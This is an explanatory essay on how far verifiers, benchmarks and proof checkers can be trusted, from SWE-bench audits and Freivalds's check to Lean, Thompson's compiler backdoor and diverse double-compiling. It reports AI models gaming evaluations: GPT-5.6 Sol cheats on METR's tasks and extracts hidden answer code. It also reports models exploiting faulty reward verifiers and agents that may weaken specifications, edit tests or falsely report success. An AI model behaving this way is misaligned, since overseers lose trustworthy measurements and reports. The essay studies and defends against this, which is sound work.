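A test suite can lose its value as a measure when the systems it tests improve, even though its verdicts are easy to reproduce and its behaviour does not change as a neural network's does after further training. SWE-bench Verified began with unusually careful checks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks in 2024, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound.

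In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of at least 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required code details that a correct repair did not need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

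These faults mainly cause false rejections. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. These could explain at most 23% of the failures of a model that solves 30% of the benchmark, but up to 86% for a model that solves 80.9%, the best result OpenAI cites. Faults that hardly mattered when models were weak can therefore dominate comparisons between strong models.

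The producers had also changed by memorizing parts of the benchmark. Its tasks come from public software projects, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a later version of the software that used the parameter the tests required. Passing such a test is evidence of memory more than of skill. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on its own evaluations with the benchmark, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

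OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Software agents and a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, or 27.4%. Human engineers, five to a task, found faults in 249, or 34.1%.

Some of these faults cause false acceptances. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose tests that let incomplete work pass as the main fault. The figure from the agent review was 4.1%. The true figure may be higher, because the search for faulty tasks relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include wrong repairs that passed.

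The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. By the agent review's count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7.7% of the tasks were broken ones that a model passed. By the engineers' count, the figure is at least 14.4%. On those tasks, the models may have met unstated requirements or made incomplete repairs, and it is impossible to determine which from the score alone.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

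A capable producer can also attack the test procedure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its tests estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task can take skilled people before the model's success rate falls to half. GPT-5.6 Sol often passed by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

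The result depends on how METR treats those attempts. If it counts them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon is over 270 hours. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks then have no data.

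Each way of scoring cheats measures something different. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting cheats as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Longer testing of the same kind would narrow the intervals but not settle how to score an attempt in which the model cheated.

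All three figures also depend on METR having noticed the cheating. METR warns that if later models show bad behaviour less often, they may have learned to hide it. A drop in detected cheating would then be poor evidence that the test had become more trustworthy.

### Fresh, hidden and hostile tests

Someone who still wants to rely on a track record can reply that testers should keep renewing it. Testers can collect new cases from the current producer, keep some tests secret, and attack the verifier themselves before the producer does. Each measure helps with a different part of the problem.

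Retesting a verifier helps when the cases it judges have changed. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring its errors on the producer's own answers at the start and end of training. The measurements also have to be frequent enough to catch rapid changes. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, or 12,800 answers, so a check every 100 steps would have come too late.

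Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for part of the training. Using it on one step in ten was mostly enough to keep accuracy from levelling off too early, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behavior that fooled the faulty verifier and combined it with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier's record stayed as bad as before.

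Keeping a verifier hidden limits how far a producer can search for its errors. If a producer gets only ten tries at a verifier with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and learns nothing useful from the verdicts, the chance of a false acceptance is about 0.1%. A verifier that supplies the training reward cannot stay hidden, because the model needs its verdicts to learn. Developers can instead keep a second verifier for evaluation only, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But if they train 20 models and release the one it scores highest, they have begun to search for that verifier's errors too.

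Hostile tests measure how easily a producer could find an error in the verifier. A tester who writes a worthless answer already knows the right verdict, as with planted errors. Some of these tests can run before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes fuzzing, in which a program generates many answers and looks for any that the verifier accepts but a stricter verifier rejects. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared seven deliberately faulty verifiers with an exact one on generated cases, also before any model had trained against them.

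A successful attack proves that the verifier has a fault and gives its developers something to repair, but a failed attack is harder to interpret. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out that a false acceptance rate of zero in its tests applies only to the cases it generated, and that its stricter verifier is not a proof of correctness. A million failed attempts by one program may all miss the same fault, so they do not count as a million independent tests.

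Counting whole attacks makes more sense. If 30 independent teams with similar skills and resources all fail to fool a verifier, the 95% upper bound on the next such team's chance of success is about 10%. This record is directly relevant to the threat from a producer that searches for ways to fool the verifier. But even 30 expensive attacks can't rule out a one-in-ten chance of success, and the bound does not apply to a more skilled team.

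After a verifier is repaired, its track record has to be built again. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained language-model judges on inputs that had fooled them. The average number of false acceptances during later training runs fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight of the collapses that false acceptances had caused. However, a new search against the repaired judges still found inputs that they wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

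The strength of the attacker matters even when a verifier has shown no problems in a full training run. The original rechecker that Huang and colleagues used showed no sign of trouble during training, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. But when they attacked it directly, several kinds of worthless answer fooled it more than 20% of the time. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to find these answers.

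## How construction can make a verifier reliable

Some verifiers come with a proof that they will almost certainly reject any wrong candidate, even one that a producer designed to fool them. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the earliest in 1977. It checks the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers.

### Freivalds's check

To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, a program works out each entry of the product from a row of A and a column of B. It multiplies their first numbers together, then their second numbers and so on, and adds up the results. If both tables have n rows and n columns, this takes n³ multiplications. Suppose a producer claims that the product is C. The verifier could redo the whole calculation, but Freivalds found a cheaper test:

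1. Toss a fair coin n times to get a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two columns are the same, and reject it otherwise.

If C is right, the columns always match, so the verifier never rejects it. For an example of a wrong C, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer gives the last number as 51.

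| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The four columns are equally likely, so the verifier has a 50% chance of accepting this C. No wrong C has a better chance. The proof, which Alexandrova and Lei (2013) give in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes on randomised algorithms, uses the table of errors D = AB − C:

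1. The difference between A(Br) and Cr is Dr, so the verifier accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero.
2. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that is not zero. Call it d, and suppose it is in row i and column j.
3. Imagine that the verifier has tossed every coin except the one for position j of r. Entry i of Dr will then be some number s if the last coin gives 0, and s + d if it gives 1.
4. Since d is not zero, s and s + d cannot both be zero. At least one result of the last toss therefore makes the verifier reject, and the chance of acceptance is at most 1/2.

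Each time the verifier repeats the test with new coin flips, the chance that a wrong product C passes every round halves. After 20 rounds, that chance is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product takes a billion.

Recomputing some of C's entries would be a much weaker test. If one of C's million entries is wrong, recomputing a randomly chosen entry has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error. Each round of Freivalds's check has a 50% chance, because every entry of Cr combines a whole row of C.

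A verifier is even less likely to accept a wrong product if it chooses the numbers in r from a wider range. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, where numbers wrap around to zero at p, a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/p. *Explicit H₃ relation in the diagrammatic Hecke category* (2026), a pure mathematics paper, offers a test of this kind for readers whose computers are not powerful enough for the full calculation. A wrong certificate passes one run of this test with probability at most 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4 billion.

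### A bound for the worst input

The 50% probability in Freivalds's theorem is over the verifier's coin flips, so it holds for every wrong matrix. A user doesn't need to ask whether the next matrix resembles earlier ones. A track record would need about 3 million rejected wrong products to support an error rate of one in a million, and that rate would apply only to similar products.

A producer also gains much less by trying repeatedly. If it submits 10,000 wrong products and the verifier checks each in 20 rounds with new coin flips, the chance that any of them passes is at most about 1%. With 40 rounds, the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million. The producer can't predict the next flips, even if it studies the verifier's code and all its earlier verdicts.

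The guarantee no longer holds if the producer can predict r. In the example, a producer that knows r will be (1, 1) can add 1 to one entry of the correct product and subtract 1 from the entry beside it. The resulting matrix, with rows (20, 21) and (43, 50), then passes every time. If the matrices have more than 20 columns, a producer that knows all 20 choices of r in advance can defeat all 20 rounds, because some error will always pass every check.

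The verifier must therefore choose r after the producer has committed to the proposed product C. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a design that freezes C before testing it. Later calculations may use only the frozen copy, since otherwise the system could check one product and use another. With three rounds modulo a large prime, the chance that a given wrong product passes is below 1 in 10⁵⁴. A wrong verdict is then far more likely to come from a fault elsewhere in the system.

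A check this fast may have to use randomness. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, argues that for exact arithmetic on real numbers, the work of any check that is always right must grow essentially as fast as the work of multiplying the matrices. Generative AI developed the core of the proof, and Chen invites others to verify it.

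### Program checking

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in 1989. Their program checker takes a program P and one input, and decides whether to accept P's answer on that input. It may also run P on other inputs. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer.
- If P's answer on the given input is wrong, the checker reports a fault.

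The checker does not have to find out whether P is right on every input, which would usually be much harder. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to do less work of its own than solving the problem would take, so that it could not be a second copy of P.

One of their examples concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose P reports that the graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin, picks G for heads or H for tails, shuffles the labels, and runs P to test whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. If P is right, it answers yes after heads and no after tails.

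If G and H are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of H, so P's answer matches the coin only half the time. The chance that it matches in all 20 rounds is below one in a million. If P instead reports that the graphs are isomorphic, the checker runs P on a series of modified graphs to find a relabelling that turns G into H, then tests that relabelling directly.

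The evidence here comes from the program under suspicion, as it did for Roxanne's fuel gauge, but a wrong answer will probably fail this test.

### Certificates

A producer can make checking easier by supplying a certificate along with its answer. For example, a SAT solver is given a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. It decides whether any choice of values meets them all. If the answer is yes, the values themselves are the certificate. If the answer is no, there are no values to inspect, so the solver has to supply a proof. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses:

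1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate, in a format called LRAT, has two steps. Step 5 adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. To check it, the verifier sets x to false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, so x must be true. Step 6 claims a contradiction and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 requires x to be true, clause 3 then requires y to be true, and clause 4 rules that out, so no choice of values satisfies all the clauses.

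The certificate lists the clauses in the order they are needed, so the verifier never has to search, and its program can be short enough for people to prove it correct. Nobody has to trust the solver, because a mistake in it can at worst produce a certificate that a sound verifier rejects. Unlike Freivalds's check, this one remains reliable even if the producer knows everything about the verifier.

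The certificate must still be about the right problem. Philipp found that a solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. In one test, the input assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed x = 2. Sundance reported a contradiction and supplied a valid proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because it received only Sundance's version of the problem. His checkers for this richer kind of problem avoid the mistake by reading the original input directly.

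### Two designs for proof assistants

Formal mathematical proofs are certificates too, and proof assistants protect them in two main ways. One is the LCF design, which Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s and named after their system for a Logic for Computable Functions. HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq) all use it, according to *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016).

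In an LCF system, "theorem" is a type of data that only the kernel's functions can create. Each function applies one rule of the logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q", or stops with an error if given anything else. Users can write programs that search for proofs in any way, but those programs can obtain a theorem only by calling the kernel. The programming language enforces this by rejecting code that would create a theorem by other means.

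Adams uses the proof of the Kepler conjecture to show how much this design can protect. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The formal version of the proof's main text has about 450,000 lines of code from many contributors, which produce about 1.3 billion kernel steps. If the kernel and the programming language work correctly, no mistake in those lines can turn an invalid step into a theorem.

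An LCF system does not need to keep the proof steps once it has created a theorem. Anyone rechecking the result may have to rerun the whole proof, which took about 5,000 hours of processing for one part of the Kepler proof. They also have to use the same kernel or translate the work for another system. Adams warns that nearly all proof assistants have had a logical fault in some earlier version.

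The other design goes back to Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath project, which began in the late 1960s. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores complete proofs in a form that a small, independent program can recheck. People who distrust the original system can write their own checker in a different programming language. The stored proofs can be very large, but nobody has to trust the software that produced them. Lean's kernel checks each theorem, and Lean can also export the proofs for other programs to check.

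### One proof from search to verdict

Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, determined which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others. Each law describes an operation, written ◊, that combines two elements into one. Two of the laws are:

Law 999: x = y ◊ ((z ◊ w) ◊ (y ◊ x))

Law 86: x = y ◊ (z ◊ (y ◊ x))

A law holds if the equation is true for every choice of elements. To prove that law 999 implies law 86, the project used Vampire, an automatic theorem prover. Vampire is complicated software that may contain bugs, so the project did not accept its word for anything. The proof reached Lean's kernel in these steps:

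1. A script gave Vampire law 999 and the assumption that law 86 fails. If it fails, there are elements a, b and c for which a ≠ b ◊ (c ◊ (b ◊ a)).
2. Vampire searched for a contradiction and found that it could combine law 999 with itself. The law writes any element x as y combined with something else, so every element is a product. An arbitrary element can therefore take the place of z ◊ w, which turns law 999 into law 86.
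3. Vampire applied the new equation to a, b and c. The assumption became a ≠ a, which is impossible.
4. The script translated Vampire's record of these steps into a Lean file. Each line named the earlier lines it used and the rule that combined them.
5. Lean built a complete proof from the file, and the kernel checked that every part was valid and that the whole proved the stated theorem.

If Vampire had made an invalid step, Lean would have failed to rebuild the proof and reported an error. The kernel only had to confirm that the useful combination in step 2 was correct, not search for it.

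The project also had some false proofs. Its members sometimes misplaced "for all" when they typed a problem into an automatic prover, and the prover then appeared to settle the one implication that the project never decided. A sound kernel would reject such a proof, because it would check the proof against the intended theorem in the Lean file, not the mistyped one.

### Proving the kernel correct

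A kernel is a program, so people can try to prove it correct. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves in the same way as the source code.

The proof for Candle shows that its kernel derives only valid statements. It also shows that no program a user runs inside Candle can create a theorem without the kernel, so the LCF protection no longer depends on an unproved programming language. Together with the compiler's proof, this establishes that every theorem Candle's machine code outputs is valid in Candle's logic. Abrahamsson and colleagues checked the work in HOL4, another proof assistant, and needed an extra assumption about sets because of Gödel's limit.

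Lean does not yet have a result like this. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) describes a complete second checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. Writing it in Lean makes it possible to prove theorems about its code, which Carneiro has started to do.

So far, Carneiro has written an exact definition of Lean's rules, proved some of their basic properties, and proved that some of Lean4Lean's functions follow the rules. He has not yet proved most of the checker correct. The largest theoretical gap concerns inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Lean4Lean checks such definitions, but he has not yet worked out exactly which conditions they must meet to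 be safe. Since inductive types appear throughout Lean's mathematics, the finished part of the proof does not establish the soundness of any ordinary development.

For now, Lean4Lean is mainly useful as an independent second checker. Its unfinished proof has already led Carneiro to a soundness bug in the original kernel, which is now fixed.

### Verified checkers written by AI agents

Experts have spent years on proofs such as those behind CakeML and Candle. In November 2026, Philipp reported that AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, had written a set of verified checkers. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no one reviewed the code or the proofs.

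The work responds to a weakness in Verus, a tool that verifies programs written in Rust. Verus turns each claim about a program into logical formulas and accepts the claim if the solver z3 reports that the formulas contradict one another. People have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3, and an agent that earns a reward whenever Verus accepts its program could learn to exploit these bugs.

Philipp's threat model assumes that any agent may make mistakes or cheat. An agent might weaken a specification until it is trivial, insert an unproved assumption, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker or falsely report success. The model also assumes that solvers may give wrong answers and certificates may be forged. Philipp still relies on Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, part of Verus, some programs that read the input, and the human review of the specifications. The model excludes attacks on the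 hardware or operating system.

For most certificate formats, the agents built two checkers. Some agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle, a simple checker, and a proof that the checker accepts only valid certificates. Other agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. After review, software guards blocked the agents that wrote the checkers from changing the specifications. The specifications and their Rust counterparts come to about 5,100 lines, compared with the roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote.

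Verus used z3 to verify the faster Rust checkers, so they depended on a solver that Philipp had set out not to trust. He therefore modified z3 to produce certificates and had the Rust checkers examine them. An Isabelle checker, which does not depend on z3 or Verus, also had to accept each certificate. Without it, the Rust checkers would only have been approving their own proofs, which would have been circular.

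| Source of the certificates | Accepted |
|---|---|
| z3, for Verus's formulas | 3,726 of 3,726 |
| SAT solvers | 206 of 206 |
| clingo, a solver for logic programs | 15,662 of 15,693 |

These figures show that the checkers rarely reject good certificates from this collection, but not how they would do on other people's software, because the formulas in the first row came from the checkers themselves and 17 small example programs made for this or earlier work by Philipp. The verified Rust checker for SAT certificates was as fast as the fastest unverified one when each used a single processor thread.

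The evidence about false acceptances comes mainly from the proofs, and hostile tests support it. In one series of tests, the two SAT checkers rejected all of the roughly 3,200 certificates they should have rejected. Similar tests found soundness faults in three existing unverified checkers. One of these checkers, which comes with the widely used program drat-trim, accepted a claim of contradiction with no supporting steps, although the clauses could all be true together.

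Philipp also planted defects to see whether they would be caught. The SAT checker rejected every forged certificate, but the ordinary software around the checkers did worse. The controls missed all seven meaningless tests, such as one that compared a file with itself. One altered checker printed "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected, because the checker's own correctness proof did not cover the few lines that print the verdict.

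After repairs, the system stopped every planted defect, but Philipp's agents had made the repairs with those defects in mind, which weakens the evidence. The agents also came from a single family of models, so they may miss the same errors. This matters most for the specifications and the parts of the system without proofs.

### Why learned verifiers have no such proof

Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model that grades answers. A soundness proof needs an exact statement of what counts as a wrong answer. For a matrix product, that statement is AB ≠ C, but no such statement exists for a bad essay or unhelpful medical advice. A written rubric is only a partial substitute. The medical model, for example, scored well on its rubric while making more false claims.

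Some learned verifiers have an exact standard, such as those that grade answers to arithmetic problems. Testers have found worthless answers that many of these verifiers accept. Even when testers have found none, proving that a verifier never accepts a wrong answer would require showing that its calculations, which use billions of learned numbers, give the right verdict on every possible answer. Nobody knows how to do this. Researchers have proved narrower facts about some neural networks, for example that small changes to a particular picture will not alter its label, but such a proof does not show that the label is right.

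Repeating Freivalds's test makes it more reliable because its random choices give each round at least a 50% chance of catching any wrong matrix product. A language model's verdicts can also vary between runs, but it may accept some wrong answers every time, and repeating the check would not catch those.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study how a person could safely accept a language model's claim after a series of checks. Their method needs a known limit on the chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the claim's producer uses, so a learned checker's average performance is not enough.

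In some tasks, people can get such a limit without relying on the model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks one randomly chosen requirement against fixed records. If the schedule breaks at least one of 50 requirements, the organiser has at least a 2% chance of finding a conflict, however persuasively the model defends the schedule. This is much weaker than Freivalds's 50%, and with so few requirements it would be better to check them all.

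Freivalds's check can be useful for language models because running one consists largely of multiplying matrices. *Maverick* (2026) draws on it in a method for confirming that an untrusted server has run a model correctly. Such a method could give a user strong evidence that a verdict came from a particular grader. That evidence would cover only the arithmetic, however, and a grader that runs exactly as its developers intended can still accept a wrong answer.

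## What a design argument leaves out

A proof that a checker is sound applies to a mathematical model of it, but the checker people use is a program running on a physical machine. In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer used this difference to argue against program verification. He argued that people can establish facts about an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but that they can learn how a running program behaves only from experience because it causes physical events. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility".

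### Fetzer's critics

Fetzer's article drew angry letters. One of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that Fetzer had wrongly taken verification to promise an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a quicker refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is true of everything, one step of logic proves that any real program meets it. So Fetzer's claim is false as stated, but nobody would rely on a program just because it meets such a specification.

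In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Barwise reports a more substantial reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who proposed to narrow the gap layer by layer. If proofs cover the software and the hardware design down to the logic gates, the only remaining step is from a physical gate to the simple mathematical function it computes. They argued that anyone who thinks this step is hopeless must also think that physics cannot use mathematics. Their aim was to make highly accurate predictions about running programs rather than to achieve certainty.

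Fetzer is right that the last step depends on experience. Engineers believe that a gate works because they have tested gates like it. They trust the steel in a bridge for the same reason, and their calculations are still useful. A person relying on a verifier needs a low rate of false acceptance, and a proof can lower that rate by excluding many kinds of error, even if not all.

Barwise largely sided with the verifiers on this point. People understand computers well because they built them, so the mathematical models of computers are unusually good. He worried more about models of the computer's surroundings, such as its users and the situations in which it will run. He noted that many faults in working systems come from situations nobody anticipated, and that a program can carry out its algorithm perfectly even when the algorithm is wrong for the job. Similarly, a proof checker may verify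 a formal statement that differs from what the mathematician wanted to know.

### Proving the wrong statement

A small slip in a formal statement can turn a famous problem into a trivial one. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Suppose someone writes "if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime" instead of "p and p + 2 are both prime". Any p larger than N that is not prime satisfies this condition, because an "if" statement is true in logic when its first half is false. The new statement can be proved in a few lines, and a sound kernel would correctly accept the proof.

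*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of research problems stated in Lean. It reports that in 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, to prove the collection's version of Erdős problem 124. That version contained an unintended assumption, which weakened the theorem, and Lean would have accepted a proof that used it. Aristotle's proof happened not to use the assumption, so the result holds without it.

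In another case, people first had to decide what the right statement was. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that Aristotle had found a proof. The problem's wording on the Erdős problems website was vague at the time, and it was unclear what Erdős had intended, a question Lean could not have settled. After further work with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced another formal proof two days later, and the write-up treats the problem as solved.

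DeMillo and Lipton's worry about translation into Lean is therefore well founded, and researchers have begun to measure how often translation goes wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 recent papers. They reviewed every statement in depth, but a later audit by language models still found mistakes in 11 of them (22%).

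The audit found seven other papers whose published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem, for example, bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of a logarithm, and the bound fails when the logarithm is zero. Browning and colleagues fixed all these problems before releasing the collection.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tests AI-written formal statements without a human reader. If a problem has only one right answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements for 626 such problems, the test showed that 1.8% of the statements were wrong. When open-weight models wrote them, Lean accepted proofs of at least one answer for 46% of the statements and of two answers for 5.4%, so at least 12% of the statements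 with an accepted proof were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses a wrong statement if the provers find a proof of only one answer.

Other measurements give higher figures, but on less evidence. In *Magenta* (2026), a language-model judge rejected 67% of the AI-written statements that had passed Lean's check for correct form, though the judge may have been wrong. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), one of the researchers read seven AI-written formalisations that had passed Lean and found three unfaithful, including one that covered only one direction of an equivalence.

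Revising statements to pass Lean can add to the problem. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent revise its statements in response to Lean's error messages. Many more statements then passed Lean, but nearly half of the gain came from statements that failed a separate test of meaning. That test requires two language models to agree, and it matched the majority of human readers in 91.5% of audited cases.

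Even a low rate of misstatement can matter a lot for open problems, because a misstated problem is often much easier than the intended one. Suppose an AI system attempts 10,000 conjectures, of which 5% are misstated, and proves half of the misstated ones but only 1% of the others. Then 250 of its 345 proofs, or about 72%, are of misstated conjectures.

| Conjectures | Number | Proved |
|---|---|---|
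| Misstated | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly stated | 9,500 | 95 |

Even if Lean checked all 345 proofs correctly, 72% of them would still prove something other than what was asked. This fits the experience behind *Formal Conjectures*, where people who inspect the results of automated attempts mostly find misstated problems.

A misstatement that makes a theorem false is less dangerous than one that makes it easy to prove, because a sound kernel will never accept a proof of a false theorem. But people may still take a long time to understand why the proof fails. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements in a Lean library that several rounds of AI review had missed. The AI agent writing the proofs kept leaving gaps and proposing bigger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples.

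Programs can do some of the work of checking a statement. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a project can compile even when its main theorem depends on such a gap. A program can find every such gap. Programs can also test a definition on easy cases, and *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 small test statements for this purpose. But somebody must still decide which cases to test and whether the full statement means what it should.

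### Thompson's compiler

People read a checker's source code, but the machine runs a translation of it made by a compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could add a back door that appears in nobody's source code:

1. An attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
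2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source to get a corrupted compiler, installs it, and removes both changes from the source.

The compiler's source code is now clean, but compiling it with the corrupted compiler produces another corrupted compiler. Reading the source of the compiler or the password program does not reveal the attack. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not write, and he warned that an attacker could hide the same trick at a lower level, even in the hardware.

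A tampered compiler could make a proof checker accept any file that contains a certain phrase. A proof that the checker's source code is sound would remain valid, but it would not apply to the program that was running. A verified compiler such as CakeML's removes much of this worry, but people still have to trust the proof assistant that checked the compiler's proof, and that assistant is also a compiled program.

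David A. Wheeler developed a practical test for Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It needs the suspect compiler A, A's source code, and an independent compiler T. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source with itself. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Compile A's source with T. The result, A₁, will usually contain different machine code from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as the source describes.
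2. Compile A's source again, this time with A₁. Call the result A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of its source, then A and A₁ are two versions of the same compiler. They should produce identical output from identical input, so A₂ should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's changes and T does not insert them, then neither A₁ nor A₂ contains them, and comparing A₂ with A shows the difference.

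Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions. He also tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate back door. The main assumptions are:

- T translates A's source correctly. It may have other faults, and even other back doors, as long as they do not affect this job.
- The compiler described by the source always produces the same output from the same input. If it records the time of day in its output, for example, an honest compiler can fail the test.
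- The computers and programs that run the compilers and compare the results do not interfere.

A match therefore shows only that A corresponds to its source. If the source contains a back door or an ordinary mistake, A₂ will contain it too, so someone must still read or verify the source. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both A and T, or something they both run on. Using a compiler with a different history makes this harder, but the tester has to judge how independent the two compilers are.

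Ordinary compiler bugs are a more common danger than deliberate back doors. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of these were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but none were in its verified optimisation passes, according to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

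### A verified program on an unverified runtime

That post describes a test of lean-zip, a program for compressing and decompressing files. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip in Lean and proved theorems about it. One main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original.

In the spring of 2026, the post's author gave the code to a Claude agent and asked it to find bugs. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran sixteen fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program 105,823,818 times on altered inputs while other tools checked for memory errors. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against similar software.

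It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes of data, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error by declaring that it contained that much data. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

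The agent found another fault in the part of lean-zip that reads the structure of ZIP files. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part. It accepted whatever size was recorded for a file's contents, so a tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the recorded size with the size of the file.

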